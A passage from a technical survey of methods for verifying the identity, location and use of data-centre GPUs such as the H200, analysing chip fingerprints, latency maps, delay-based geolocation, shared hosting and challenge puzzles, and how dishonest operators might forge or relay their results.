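where each *φ* is +1 or −1 and anyone can calculate it from the challenge. The chip's entire secret consists of the 65 numbers *w*. In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed that standard machine learning could estimate these numbers for simulated arbiter PUFs. A few thousand recorded responses were enough to predict new ones with 99% accuracy.

Designers responded with more complicated circuits, such as ones that combine the outputs of several chains, and attackers responded with better models. In general, the security of a PUF depends much more on how many unknown quantities determine its answers, and how they interact, than on the number of seeds.

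The race on the H200 looks uncomfortably similar. In the simplest model, the thread on SM *i* reaches the counter in round *r* at time

*t*ᵢ(*r*) = *d*ᵢ(*r*) + *a*ᵢ + noise

where *d*ᵢ(*r*) is the waiting time set by the seed, and *a*ᵢ is the time the request takes to reach the counter on this particular chip. Suppose a seed makes SM 1 wait 100 clock cycles and SM 2 wait 103. On a chip where the requests take 10 and 5 cycles, SM 2 arrives first, at 108 cycles against 110. On a chip where they take 5 and 6, SM 1 wins by 105 to 109. Anyone who knows the *a*ᵢ can work this out on paper.

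There would be only 132 such numbers per chip, and an operator who had the chip for a week could record about 200,000 runs and estimate the numbers from them. To predict a fingerprint of 10,000 rounds, the operator would then calculate and sort 1.32 million arrival times, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a second. The operator could also use a second H200 as the decoy and adjust the waiting time on each SM to compensate for the differences between the two chips. The forgery wouldn't have to be perfect, because the verifier must tolerate the noise of an honest chip.

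A real H200 is surely more complicated. Requests that arrive close together may delay each other, and the choice of thread may matter. An SM that falls behind in one round may also start the next one late. Each of these effects would make the chip harder to model, but nobody knows how much they contribute to the fingerprint, not even Tee and Happel, who designed the function without a detailed understanding of the hardware.

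In a separate test, they ran 16 seeds on eight H200s and found that fingerprints from different seeds were clearly farther apart than fingerprints from the same seed. This rules out replaying an answer to an old seed. The simple model also predicts this result, because a new seed changes all the waiting times on every chip. An adversary can find this shared part of the change by running the new seed on any other H200. The test doesn't show whether the part peculiar to one chip also changes with the seed in a way that the adversary can't calculate. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on a chip's answers to some seeds and measure how well it predicts the chip's answers to the rest.

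### Functions that are slow to simulate

Another line of research assumes that an adversary can simulate the device, but too slowly to meet a deadline that the device itself can meet. In 2009, Nathan Beckmann and Miodrag Potkonjak proposed "public PUFs", whose owners publish a complete description of the device, which lets anyone compute its responses. Rührmair proposed a similar idea called SIMPL, for "simulation possible, but laborious".

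This means the verifier no longer needs a list of recorded answers. It can send any challenge, note the time of the reply, and check the answer later with a slow simulation. PUFatt also let the verifier calculate responses from a description of the chip, although its description had to stay secret.

Tee and Happel can't use this approach at present. They have no description of an H200 from which to calculate its fingerprint, so they need enrolment. They also have no measurement of how much faster the chip is than the best simulator. A simulator that followed every clock cycle of an H200 would be far too slow to meet the deadline, but an adversary needs to simulate only the race, and only as accurately as the verifier's tolerance requires. Designers of public PUFs can choose circuits that are slow to simulate because many parts interact, but the H200's circuits are already fixed, and NVIDIA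 designed them for other purposes.

### Many functions instead of one

Tee and Happel acknowledge that it would be hard to prove any one function secure, and suggest developing many. An adversary would be unlikely to break them all, and even one who had broken every known function could still face new ones in the next round of challenges.

Keeping the functions secret would help somewhat, because an operator who sees a program for the first time has about three seconds to answer, which is too little time to study how the chip behaves. But the verifier needs the chip's correct answers beforehand, so it must run the secret functions at enrolment, before the operator owns the chip. It can't write a new function five years later for chips that are already abroad. Each function also stops being secret as soon as the verifier sends it. Splitting 1,000 seeds among ten functions takes no extra enrolment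 time, but the verifier would probably save some functions for the most important checks.

The functions would also have to depend on different properties of the chip. If ten programs all depend on the same 132 request times, an adversary who has worked out those times from one program could predict the results of the other nine.

### Heat, age and transport

Tee and Happel have not tested whether a fingerprint survives transport, a power cycle, a change in temperature or years of use, and they list stability among the questions that need more work. All of these conditions are unavoidable in practice, because the chip leaves the factory after enrolment and goes into a different server in another building. Restarting the computers cut DrawnApart's accuracy on one set of desktops to about half, so the H200 fingerprints may be unstable too.

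If fingerprints do change with temperature, Tee and Happel suggest recording them under several conditions or modelling the change and correcting for it. Recording 1,000 seeds at three temperatures would raise enrolment time from 6.4 to 19 hours per chip. Modelling takes less factory time, but the better the verifier can calculate how heat changes a fingerprint, the more likely an adversary can calculate the fingerprint too.

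Ageing is harder to handle in advance, because nobody can enrol a chip in the state it will be in after three years of heavy use. The verifier could follow gradual changes by updating the chip's stored fingerprint after each successful check. But an operator could then replace that fingerprint with a decoy's in small steps, each within the tolerance.

Tee and Happel also expect larger fleets to need more runs at both enrolment and checking, so their eight runs per seed may be too few. To test security, they call for repeated red-teaming, in which researchers try to break the scheme as an adversary would, and say that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would help a great deal. NVIDIA, which has that knowledge, could test the simple model of the race against its own timing data for the H200 and run the program on many more than 24 chips before they leave the factory.

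## Memory-latency maps of rented GPUs

The order in which SMs reach a shared counter probably depends on how long each request takes to cross the chip. A program can measure these travel times by timing reads from memory. In 2026, Alpay and Alpay proposed using a table of these times as a fingerprint. They combine it with other evidence in a "topology certificate", which is supposed to let a customer check which cloud GPU he has rented, its model and roughly where it is. The customer doesn't need a manufacturer's key or administrator rights. Alpay and Alpay tried this on five rented GPUs from three generations.

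### From timed reads to a certificate

The probe is a small program that runs on every SM, records the SM's number, and times reads from several regions of the GPU's memory. Each value it reads contains the address of the next read, so the reads can't overlap. If 8,192 reads take 2,293,760 clock cycles, the average latency is 280 cycles. The results form a table, or map, with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region.

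A second program condenses the readings as they arrive into sufficient statistics, a few totals that preserve the information the verifier needs. For example, the readings 279, 280 and 281 have a count of 3, a sum of 840 and a sum of squares of 235,202, which are enough to calculate the average (280) and the variance (0.67).

The certificate contains the statistics, the probe's settings, hashes of its code, the results of a location test, and a compressed archive of the raw data. A verifier with an ordinary computer can confirm that the files match their hashes, compare the map with an earlier one, look for the memory layout of the claimed chip model, and check whether the network delays are consistent with the claimed location.

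To see whether the map is stable, Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots, about one a minute. The median variation over time was 0.09 cycles.

### Distance and disabled SMs

A read from an SM travels across a network of wires and switches to the L2 cache, which all the SMs share. The cache is split into slices in different parts of the chip. Jin, Rocca and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Real GPU NoC Characteristics* that a read on a V100 took 175 to 248 cycles, depending on the SM and the slice. A read took 180 cycles between one neighbouring SM and slice, and 217 between an SM and a slice at opposite ends of the same two blocks.

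SMs that are close together have similar latencies to each slice. NVIDIA groups SMs into clusters of up to 14 on the V100 and 18 on the H100. The correlation was 0.998 for two SMs in the same cluster and −0.365 for two in distant clusters. Jin and colleagues conclude that latencies can reveal where an SM is on the chip.

If latency depended only on distance, all chips of one model would have the same map, because they share a design. Manufacturing differences in the wires and transistors might change the travel times slightly. A larger difference could come from disabled SMs. Most large chips have defects, so NVIDIA disables faulty SMs in pairs and numbers the rest consecutively. As a simplified example, suppose two chips each have five SMs in a row, with latencies of 250, 260, 270, 280 and 290 cycles. If the first SM is disabled on one chip and the last on the other, their maps are 260,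 270, 280, 290 and 250, 260, 270, 280. The maps differ by 10 cycles at every entry, although the circuits on both chips are equally fast.

In *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out which cluster each SM belongs to on 28 H200s. An H200 has 132 of the design's 144 SMs, in eight clusters. On 23 of the chips, six clusters had 16 SMs and two had 18. Three chips had one cluster of 12 SMs, three of 16 and four of 18, and the other two chips each had a unique arrangement. The method takes less than a minute per GPU, and its results fully matched those of a debugging tool.

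Units of the same model therefore differ in a way that ordinary software can detect. The cluster sizes carry less than one bit of information, because most of the chips share an arrangement. The exact positions of the disabled SMs could carry much more. There are about 156 million ways to switch off six of 72 pairs, which would give 27 bits if all were equally likely and could be told apart on a latency map. Fan and colleagues were studying how to schedule work and didn't test either condition. Unlike most physical fingerprints, the pattern of disabled SMs shouldn't change with temperature or age.

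### Signatures of a chip model

The L2 cache of many recent data-centre GPUs has two halves, and each SM is nearer to one of them. Reads from the farther half take longer, so a program can sort the SMs into two groups by timing their reads. Alpay and Alpay treat this grouping as a signature of the GPU model. They found no split on the V100, two groups of 66 SMs on the H200, and two groups of 74 on the B200. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and crossing from one to the other added 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds.

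Other measurements make this signature look less reliable. *DGNA* (Liu, Chen and Carlson, 2026) maps an A100 and an H100. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) gives latencies for the H20, another Hopper chip.

| GPU | SMs in the two halves | Read from near half of the cache | Read from far half | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 46 and 62 | 218 cycles | 379 cycles | Liu and colleagues |
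| H100 SXM5 | 66 and 66 | 295 cycles | 470 cycles | Liu and colleagues |
| H20 | – | 276 cycles | 446 cycles | *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* |
| H200 | 66 and 66 on some chips; up to 12 apart on others | 309 cycles | 466 cycles | Fan and colleagues |
| B200 | 74 and 74, 72 and 76, or 70 and 78 | 364 cycles | 725 cycles | Fan and colleagues |

The H100 that Liu and colleagues measured has the same 66/66 split as an H200, so the split can't distinguish the two models. A verifier that required 66/66 or 74/74 would also reject some genuine H200s and B200s, because disabled SMs can leave the halves unequal. An undivided cache doesn't identify a V100 either, since Liu and colleagues found one on the RTX 5090 too. The split might still expose a crude substitution, such as a V100 in place of a B200.

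The reported penalties on the B200 are harder to reconcile. Fan and colleagues measured a gap of 361 cycles for the cache and 368 for HBM, about twelve times what Alpay and Alpay report. Averaging may explain the difference. According to Fan and colleagues, the GPU finely mixes 4-kilobyte blocks of memory from its two halves, so a larger region contains blocks from both, and averaging over the region would cancel most of the gap. If 54% of a region's blocks were on one side, only about 30 of the 368 cycles would remain.

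Measured latency also depends on which instruction the probe uses. On the A100, Liu and colleagues measured cache latencies of around 200 cycles with ordinary reads, but many of around 350 or 500 cycles with a special instruction that other researchers had used. A verifier's reference values are therefore valid only for the exact version of the probe that produced them.

### Two L40s

The certificate's main claim is that a latency map identifies an individual chip. Alpay and Alpay report that a classifier separated "distinct Blackwell dies" with 100% accuracy by comparing each snapshot with the others, using the map's shape and not its overall level. However, the two chips were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA's specifications list 170 SMs for the RTX 5090 and 188 for the RTX PRO 6000, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting the rows in each map.

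Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that these are different products, and refer to two earlier papers for separating chips of the same model, but both papers are about spying on programs. *Rendered Insecure*, by Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, describes a program that shares a GPU with a victim and works out what the victim is doing, for example which website they are visiting. The program can also recover the structure of a secret neural network, such as the number of neurons in a layer (UC Riverside, 2018). *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) is about covert and side-channel attacks on systems with several GPUs. Neither paper is evidence that latency maps can separate identical chips, because recognising a website or a neural network from GPU activity is a different problem from recognising the GPU.

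Better evidence comes from *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), which compared two L40s. Only one streaming multiprocessor (SM) read at a time, to avoid congestion. On the first card, latencies ranged from 222.5 to 339.2 cycles depending on the SM and the address, while repeated measurements typically varied by only 0.006 cycles.

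The two cards had almost the same average latency, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63. Alpay and Başaran subtracted the difference in averages and found that the latencies of SMs with the same number still differed by up to 37.7 cycles, and that the differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles. They trained one classifier to tell the cards apart, which it did with 100% accuracy, and another to identify which SM had produced a set of latencies. The second classifier was right 98.6% of the time when trained and tested on the second card, but never when trained on the first card and tested on the second.

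This shows convincingly that the two cards had different maps, but the difference might come only from which SMs are disabled. An L40 has 142 of its design's 144 SMs enabled, so each card is presumably missing one of 72 pairs. If the missing pairs were in different places, the SM numbering would shift, and that alone could lower the correlation and make the SM classifier fail. Alpay and Başaran mention both disabled SMs and manufacturing variation as likely causes, but they don't separate the two. If the missing pair were the only cause, there would be at most 72 different maps, and a million L40s would fall into groups of about 14,000 with the same map. Lining up the SMs by physical position before comparing the maps would show how much difference remains.

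The cards also ran different driver versions, in different host computers. The driver decides where a program's data go in memory, which affects how far each read travels. Running the probe on both cards in the same computer would rule this out. Two cards also provide only one pair to compare, while Tee and Happel's test had 276. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that two L40s can't show how maps vary across a population.

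The results on stability are mixed. After an hour at full load, the average latency of each SM had barely changed, but the finer details had. A classifier trained to locate SMs on an idle L40 was right only 8.5% of the time under load. Training it under load raised this to 91.4%. A verifier would therefore have to enrol a chip in the same condition in which it expects to check it, or use only the averages. Both this test and the six-hour run kept the same machine under continuous load, so they don't show how a map changes after a restart, a move to another server or two years of use.

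### A map that anyone can copy

A hash can show whether a file has changed since it was hashed, but not whether the file was accurate to begin with. An operator can invent a map, calculate matching statistics, hash everything, and produce a certificate that passes the same integrity checks as a genuine one. To impersonate a particular chip, he can use one of its old maps.

The map is a good fingerprint because it is stable, but this also makes it easy to replay. As with DrawnApart's traces, an operator could add a little noise to an old record to make it look new. Including a fresh random number from the verifier in the certificate would show that the operator assembled it recently, but the map inside could still be years old. Tee and Happel's seeds at least change what the chip has to measure, while the latency map is meant to be the same every time.

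A verifier could ask for a random selection of SMs and addresses, but the operator could look up the answers. He wouldn't even need the full table. Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula reproduces most of the L40's map:

latency = *μ* + *a*(SM) + *b*(address)

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* depends only on the SM, and *b* only on the address. These terms explain 87% of the variation. Adding the product of a second number for the SM and a second number for the address raises this to 98%. With 142 SMs and 256 addresses, about 800 numbers can therefore approximate a table of 36,352.

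Timing the reads from outside would not solve the problem. Ten million reads in a row take about 1.1 seconds on an L40, and the slowest SM would take about 0.23 seconds longer than the fastest, a difference a verifier could detect over the internet. But the operator's machine reports which SM did the reading, so the operator could use a fast SM and wait before answering to imitate a slower one.

Alpay and Alpay claim that the fingerprint stops relays. It would expose an operator who passed the probe to a different chip and returned that chip's map. But an operator who passed it to the enrolled chip would return a correct map wherever that chip was, and one with a stored copy of the map would need no GPU at all. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts, say that the certificate shows only that the evidence is consistent, and consider attestation through confidential computing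 stronger where it is available. These limits are sensible, but they greatly weaken the claim about relays, since a cooperative host has no reason to relay anything.

The method makes more sense for a customer who runs the probe himself than for a regulator who receives only the finished certificate and has to trust whoever ran the probe. The customer could notice that today's GPU is not the one he had yesterday. He chooses the program and when to run it, and can hide the reads among his ordinary work. To deceive him, the operator would have to tamper with the driver or with his program while it runs, which is possible but probably more trouble than most billing fraud is worth.

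### Location from 169 internet probes

The certificate's location test uses RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, called probes, that volunteers connect to the internet. Each probe contacts the rented server and times the reply. The servers did not answer ping, the usual tool for this, so Alpay and Alpay timed connections to TCP ports open to the internet.

For the B200, 168 of 169 probes gave results consistent with the claimed data centre, and together they placed the server within 44 km of it. The test also rejected all 11 decoy sites that Alpay and Alpay substituted for the real one. Precision depends on having probes nearby. Alpay and Alpay report a precision of 79 km in the region of the B200, where probes are dense, and 298 km for the V100, where the nearest reliable probe was farther away.

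In any delay-based check, the host can add delay but not remove it, so the number of consistent probes can be misleading. If "consistent" means only that no reply arrived too quickly for the claimed site, a slow reply is consistent with any site. If an operator delayed every reply by 200 milliseconds, all 169 probes would be consistent with the claimed site, wherever the server was. The verifier could detect this from the decoys, because it could no longer reject any of them. A single fast reply to a trustworthy probe near the claimed site is stronger evidence than a hundred slow replies to distant probes.

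Volunteers host the probes and report their locations, so an operator could also place a probe beside his server and register it in another city. He would then answer that probe immediately and delay his replies to all the others. The verifier could counter this by requiring fast replies to several nearby probes with different owners.

Even an accurate location result applies only to the machine that replies, and that machine could send a latency map from a chip elsewhere or from a file. Hashing the location results and the map together shows that they belong to the same certificate, but not that they came from the same machine.

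## Virtualised and shared hosting

A latency map requires a program that can reach every SM, and a timed challenge requires a GPU that isn't busy with someone else's work. Cloud customers often have neither, because they rent virtual machines, several of which may run on one physical server, and the provider decides how much of a GPU each customer gets. The provider can also later move a customer to a different GPU.

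### Five ways to provide a GPU

In whole-GPU pass-through, the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU to a single virtual machine. The customer's driver controls the GPU directly, and NVIDIA says that customers install the driver as they would on a physical machine. A program can use every SM, the whole cache and all the memory, so measurements should match those taken without virtualisation. Other customers may still share the server's processor and network connection, which can make the timing of replies less regular.

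NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a chip into fixed partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, it divides the chip's memory into eight slices and its SMs into seven. The provider combines these into up to seven instances. The smallest instance on a 40 GB A100 has 5 GB of memory, an eighth of the L2 cache and about a seventh of the SMs. Each instance also has its own paths to the cache and memory, according to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, so a neighbour's traffic should have little effect. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists MIG only for the Ampere generation and later, so the T4 does not support it.

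With time-slicing, several virtual machines take turns on one GPU through NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software. During its turn, a virtual machine has all the SMs to itself. Each virtual machine also has a fixed amount of memory, which NVIDIA says stays reserved until the provider deletes the virtual GPU.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets up to 48 programs use a GPU at the same time. NVIDIA developed it for programs that cooperate, but some operators use it for unrelated customers too. The operator can limit each program to a percentage of the SMs, but all programs share the cache, the memory bandwidth and the hardware that schedules their work.

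The GPU can also be in a different machine from the customer's program. A substitute library intercepts the program's GPU calls, such as requests to copy data or start a computation, and forwards them over the network. The remote server runs them on its own GPU and returns the results. The server controls how much of that GPU the program can access.

| Arrangement | SMs within reach | Cache | Memory |
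| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-through | All | All | All |
| Fixed partition (MIG) | From a seventh to all | Own part, from an eighth to all | Own part, from an eighth to all |
| Time-slicing (vGPU) | All, in turns | Shared over time | Fixed amount |
| Shared processes (MPS) | All or a set percentage, alongside other programs | Shared | Shared |
| Forwarded calls | Set by the remote server | Set by the remote server | Set by the remote server |

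Providers can combine these methods. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends MPS for sharing a MIG instance between several containers (isolated software packages), and NVIDIA supports time-slicing within a MIG instance on two of its RTX PRO cards.

### What sharing does to each measurement

Nobody has tested every kind of challenge in all five arrangements, but their designs suggest the following effects:

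| Arrangement | Throughput | Delay function | Rounding errors | Race order | Latency map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-through | Full | Normal | Normal | Normal | Complete |
| MIG | Falls with the size of the instance | One chain normal, many chains slower | May change with the number of SMs | Only the instance's SMs take part | Only the instance's SMs and memory |
| Time-slicing | Divided among busy customers | Stops during other customers' turns | Normal | Disturbed at each switch | Complete, with some very long readings |
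| MPS | Depends on neighbours | Slower if neighbours use the same cores | May change if there is a limit on SMs | Disturbed by neighbours' requests | Blurred by neighbours' requests |
| Forwarded calls | Nearly full for long computations | Normal, plus network delay | Those of the remote GPU | That of the remote GPU | That of the remote GPU |

Partitioning weakens fingerprints the most. The number of SMs probably influences which program NVIDIA's libraries select for a matrix product, so a slice of an H100 may round differently from a whole H100. Partitioning also leaves fewer SMs to take part in a race. The 132 SMs of an H200 form 8,646 pairs whose order of arrival could differ between chips, but a seventh of the chip has at most 19 SMs, and so at most 171 pairs.

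The latency map shrinks in the same way, and what remains may be less distinctive. According to NVIDIA, each physical cluster of SMs on the A30 maps directly to an instance. If this also holds for larger chips, all the SMs in a small instance are in the same cluster. SMs in the same cluster of a V100 had nearly the same pattern of latencies, so the rows of a small instance's map would be almost identical.

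The verifier would also need to know which part of the chip the customer has. An A100 can hold up to seven instances of the smallest size, four of that size with double the memory, or three, two, one and one of the four larger sizes, respectively. That makes 18 possible instances, and NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists the same numbers for a Hopper chip. If enrolling a whole H200 with 1,000 seeds takes 6.4 hours, and each instance takes as long, enrolling all 18 would take about 115 hours.

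Time-slicing leaves the hardware intact but interrupts the program. If four virtual machines take turns of 2 milliseconds each, a computation that normally takes one second takes about four seconds when the other three are busy and about one when they are idle. A program that measures latency can discard the readings spoiled by interruptions. Time-slicing would disrupt Tee and Happel's race more, because its 2.9 seconds of computing would spread over about 1,450 turns, and the SMs might not resume in the same order after each one.

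Under MPS, another program can interfere during the measurement itself. Its requests can delay one SM and not the next, which changes the order in which the SMs reach the counter. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, report that differences between SMs are most visible when the memory system is nearly idle. On an RTX PRO 6000, they increased the number of thread groups reading at once from 8 to about 3,000, at which point traffic levelled off at 1,637 gigabytes per second. Another program sharing the GPU through MPS could create that much traffic at any moment.

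Forwarding has almost no effect on measurements that the GPU makes with its own clock or counter. The race order and latency map describe the remote GPU accurately, and only the total time reveals that it is remote. If a program on the host exchanges 10,000 short messages with the GPU, this takes 0.1 seconds over PCIe, at 10 microseconds each, and 1 second over a network, at 100 microseconds each. But a dishonest operator can also move the host's part of the program to the remote server, which leaves only one long-distance exchange.

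### Puzzles next to language models

Other work running on a GPU can slow its response to a challenge, which makes the chip harder to identify. Monfared and colleagues want to measure this slowdown because it shows how busy the GPU is. They ran their puzzles on GPUs that were also running language models.

| Puzzle | GPU | Language models | Effect on solve times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash puzzle using 1 MB of memory per thread | T4 | TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters, about 2 GB) and Qwen2.5-7B (about 9 GB) | Moderately longer with TinyLlama, longer still with Qwen |
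| Delay puzzle with chains of 2^20 squarings | T4 | The same two, and Llama 2 (about 12 GB) | Longer, by an amount that depended on the model |
| Matrix puzzle with 32,768 rows and columns | H100 | Several sizes | Longer with larger models |

The hash puzzle data include 300 solutions for each condition, including a condition with no language model. For the delay puzzle, the number of parallel chains is 256 in the text but 128 in a chart caption. The results are charts of solve times, without average slowdowns or error rates, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

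The delay puzzle and the matrix puzzle compete with a language model for different parts of the chip. The delay puzzle runs on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic cores, which square a 2,048-bit number by breaking it into short whole numbers, multiplying these in pairs and carrying digits from one result to the next. The matrix puzzle runs almost entirely on tensor cores. A language model uses tensor cores for most of its matrix products and ordinary cores for the steps in between, though some software also runs matrix products on ordinary cores. The delay puzzle therefore slows down when the model's software uses the ordinary cores heavily, and the matrix puzzle slows down when the software keeps the tensor cores busy.

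The two puzzles are unlikely to separate tensor-core activity from ordinary-core activity completely. Both kinds of core are in the same SMs, where they share registers, fast local memory and the hardware that issues instructions. They also share the chip's power limit, so heavy use of the tensor cores can lower the clock frequency and slow the delay puzzle too. Monfared and colleagues say the matrix puzzle can measure deep-learning activity independently of the ordinary cores, but they ran the delay puzzle on the T4 and the matrix puzzle on the H100, each alongside models that probably use both kinds of core. To support their claim, they would have to run both puzzles on one GPU, first alongside a program that uses only tensor cores and then alongside one that uses only ordinary cores.

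The hash puzzle depends more on memory. Each attempt fills and rereads its own megabyte of memory, so the puzzle competes with the language model for memory bandwidth. A model reads most of its parameters for every word it generates, which may be why the 9 GB model caused more delay than the 2 GB one.

### How much of a slowdown a verifier would notice

Solve times for hash and matrix puzzles vary a great deal even on an idle chip, so the verifier needs a statistical test. Monfared and colleagues propose one that adds up the times of *n* solutions and accepts the GPU if

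total time ≤ χ² ÷ (2λ) + *n* · *t*₀

where λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second and *t*₀ is the allowance for network delay. The value of χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on *n* and on how often the verifier is willing to fail a GPU that only just meets the minimum.

They recommend at least 20 solutions. For *n* = 20 and a false-reject rate of 5%, χ² is 55.8, so the average solution may take up to 1.39 times as long as the minimum rate implies, apart from the network allowance. If a neighbour takes half of the GPU's capacity and solutions take twice as long as the minimum rate implies, the GPU fails the test about 93% of the time. If solutions take only 20% longer than that rate implies, it fails about 22% of the time. Requiring more solutions would make the test more sensitive but leave less GPU time for paying customers.

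When a GPU does fail, the verifier still doesn't know why. Suppose a fixed computation takes 100 milliseconds on an idle H100 and the answer arrives after 130. The chip may be a genuine H100 with a busy neighbour or a slower model, or the operator may have relayed the challenge to an idle H100 up to 3,000 km away. A second challenge that is twice as long helps to separate these cases, because a slow chip lengthens the whole computation while a relay adds a fixed delay:

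| Situation | Normal challenge | Double-length challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle H100 on site | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Slower chip | 130 ms | 260 ms |
| H100 with a steady load from a neighbour | 130 ms | 260 ms |
| Relay to an idle H100 | 130 ms | 230 ms |

Repeating both challenges at different times of day may distinguish the busy chip from the slow one, since the busy chip will sometimes be idle. This doesn't work on a cloud server that is always full. An operator who relays challenges can also wait another 30 milliseconds before returning the second answer, which makes the relay look exactly like a slow or busy chip on site.

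A verifier could require the GPU to be idle during the test, which is reasonable if the operator is the only user. In a public cloud, the provider would have to pause other customers' work without warning. The verifier could instead extend the deadline to allow for that work, but if it accepted times up to twice the normal length, an operator with an idle GPU could use half of the allowed time for a relay.

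### A block of random data in GPU memory

Monfared and colleagues also propose a test that occupies memory instead of the arithmetic cores. It is meant to show that a GPU is holding a large block of data in HBM and so can't be using that memory for something else.

The verifier first fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. It then waits for a random interval of up to two minutes and sends fresh random numbers. The GPU uses these to compute many copies of Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory and is slow to compute without it. In keyed mode, each copy also mixes in data from the block, and each step determines which data the next one will need. The GPU combines the results into a single hash, and the verifier checks both the hash and the response time. (An optional step ties the block to a chip model by masking it with rounding errors.)

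The researchers ran 550 measurements with the block either in HBM or in the host's memory, where the GPU had to fetch it over PCIe. The response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, a gap that a verifier could easily detect across the internet. They estimate the gap as

gap ≈ *S* ÷ *B*

where *S* is the size of the block and *B* is the bandwidth of the link. The 128 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA lists for PCIe covers both directions, so data can travel from the host to the GPU at about 64. This gives

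60 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 0.94 s

A gap of just over 350 milliseconds would be much shorter than this. Only about 22 GB can cross the link in that time, so the hash may have read little more than a third of the block. That would still be enough for the test if the operator couldn't predict which third, but the formula would be a poor guide to the deadline.

An operator could also move only part of the block to the host's memory. If it moved 6 GB and the hash read from all parts of the block equally, the delay would be about a tenth as long, or 35 milliseconds. The verifier could probably detect this with repeated challenges. Moving 1 GB would add about 6 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide.

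The operator can also exploit the timing of the challenges. After each challenge, Monfared and colleagues wait a random time between zero and 120 seconds, with all values equally likely. If the operator removes the block after every challenge, uses the memory for 30 seconds and then puts the block back, which takes about a second, a challenge arrives during those 30 seconds only 25% of the time. Monfared and colleagues see no practical advantage in exponentially distributed waiting times, but with the same average of 60 seconds, these would raise the figure to 39%, because a challenge would be just as likely right after the last one as at any other time.

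### The cost of reserving 60 GB

The test uses little power and hardly slowed down a language model in the researchers' ten-minute comparison, whereas the continuous puzzles did slow it down. The bigger drawback is memory. A 60 GB block leaves only 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB. A model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each would fill that, leaving no room for the text it is processing. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB and normally fits on two H100s, but it would need at least seven with a 60 GB block on each.

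Monfared and colleagues saw this conflict when they ran Qwen2.5-72B on the H100. The model and the block didn't fit in HBM together, so part of the block moved to the host's memory and the response became visibly slower. They regard this as a deterrent, because an operator who wants to pass the test must give up memory that a large model needs. This may suit a regulator who wants a GPU to stay idle, but it makes little sense for a cloud provider whose customers are paying for the H100's 80 GB of memory.

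The test also doesn't work on most shared GPUs. Even half of an H100's memory is 40 GB, so a 60 GB block fits only on an instance that covers the whole chip. A smaller block would fit on a smaller instance, but the rest of the chip would be free for other work.

The block shows that the GPU answering now has the data the verifier sent earlier, but it doesn't prove the GPU's identity, because the operator can copy the data, like a website cookie. Sending 60 GB over a 10-gigabit connection takes 48 seconds, after which a GPU of any model can answer if it has enough fast memory.

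### Counting chips with simultaneous challenges

Marketplaces such as Chutes have to deal with suppliers who list several GPUs but use only one to answer the challenges for all of them. This is hard to detect if the verifier tests the GPUs one after another, but much easier if it tests them all at once.

Suppose that a challenge keeps an entire chip busy for a time *t*. If two different challenges of this kind reach the same chip together, the chip has work for 2*t*. It can alternate between them or run them side by side, but it can't finish both any sooner. More generally, *k* challenges require *k* · *t* of computing time, and *m* chips can provide at most *m* · *D* before a deadline *D*. If all the answers arrive in time, then

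*m* ≥ *k* · *t* ÷ *D*

If the operator lists ten GPUs and the verifier sets a one-second challenge with a 1.2-second deadline, *m* must be at least 8.3, so the operator has at least nine chips. The verifier may need this 20% tolerance because chips of the same model differ in speed, but it lets the operator list one GPU that doesn't exist.

The challenges have to use the chip's full capacity. If each used only 40%, one chip could answer two of them at normal speed. A single chain of squarings occupies about 1% of a T4, so an operator could run dozens of chains at once on one T4 and pass it off as dozens of GPUs. A large matrix product is more suitable. The challenges must also differ from one another, or the operator could compute one answer and send it several times.

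This test measures computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so a newer GPU twice as fast as an H100 could pass for two of them. Requiring each claimed chip to hold a 60 GB block in memory is a useful second check, because an H100 has 80 GB and can't hold two blocks. But an H200 has 141 GB and could hold both.

The count also holds for shared GPUs. If two customers who take turns on one chip ran the challenge at the same time, each would get an answer in about 2*t* and could conclude that they were probably sharing. Two MIG instances barely disturb each other, so their owners would notice no such change. However, an instance with a seventh of the SMs would take about seven times as long as a whole chip if speed fell in proportion. AWS warns that speed isn't strictly proportional to instance size, so the verifier would have to measure the normal time for each size.

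The verifier cannot tell from the answers which chips computed them. An operator who has moved one of ten H100s abroad can relay its challenge to a spare H100 in another data centre, and all ten answers will be correct. Preventing this requires a tight limit on network delay. Answering two challenges on one chip adds the full computation time *t*, so with a 70-millisecond matrix product and a tolerance of 10 milliseconds, the verifier would easily notice. But the same tolerance would still allow a relay over 1,000 km, and there may be many other data centres within that radius.

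The verifier could make spare chips less useful by testing all of an operator's sites at the same time. A spare H100 that answers for one site cannot also answer for another, so the operator needs as many chips in total as they have declared. The operator could still rent extra chips for the test if they knew when it would happen. A one-second test every day would take only about 0.001% of each chip's time, but cloud customers might object to interruptions at random moments.

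### A different chip every morning

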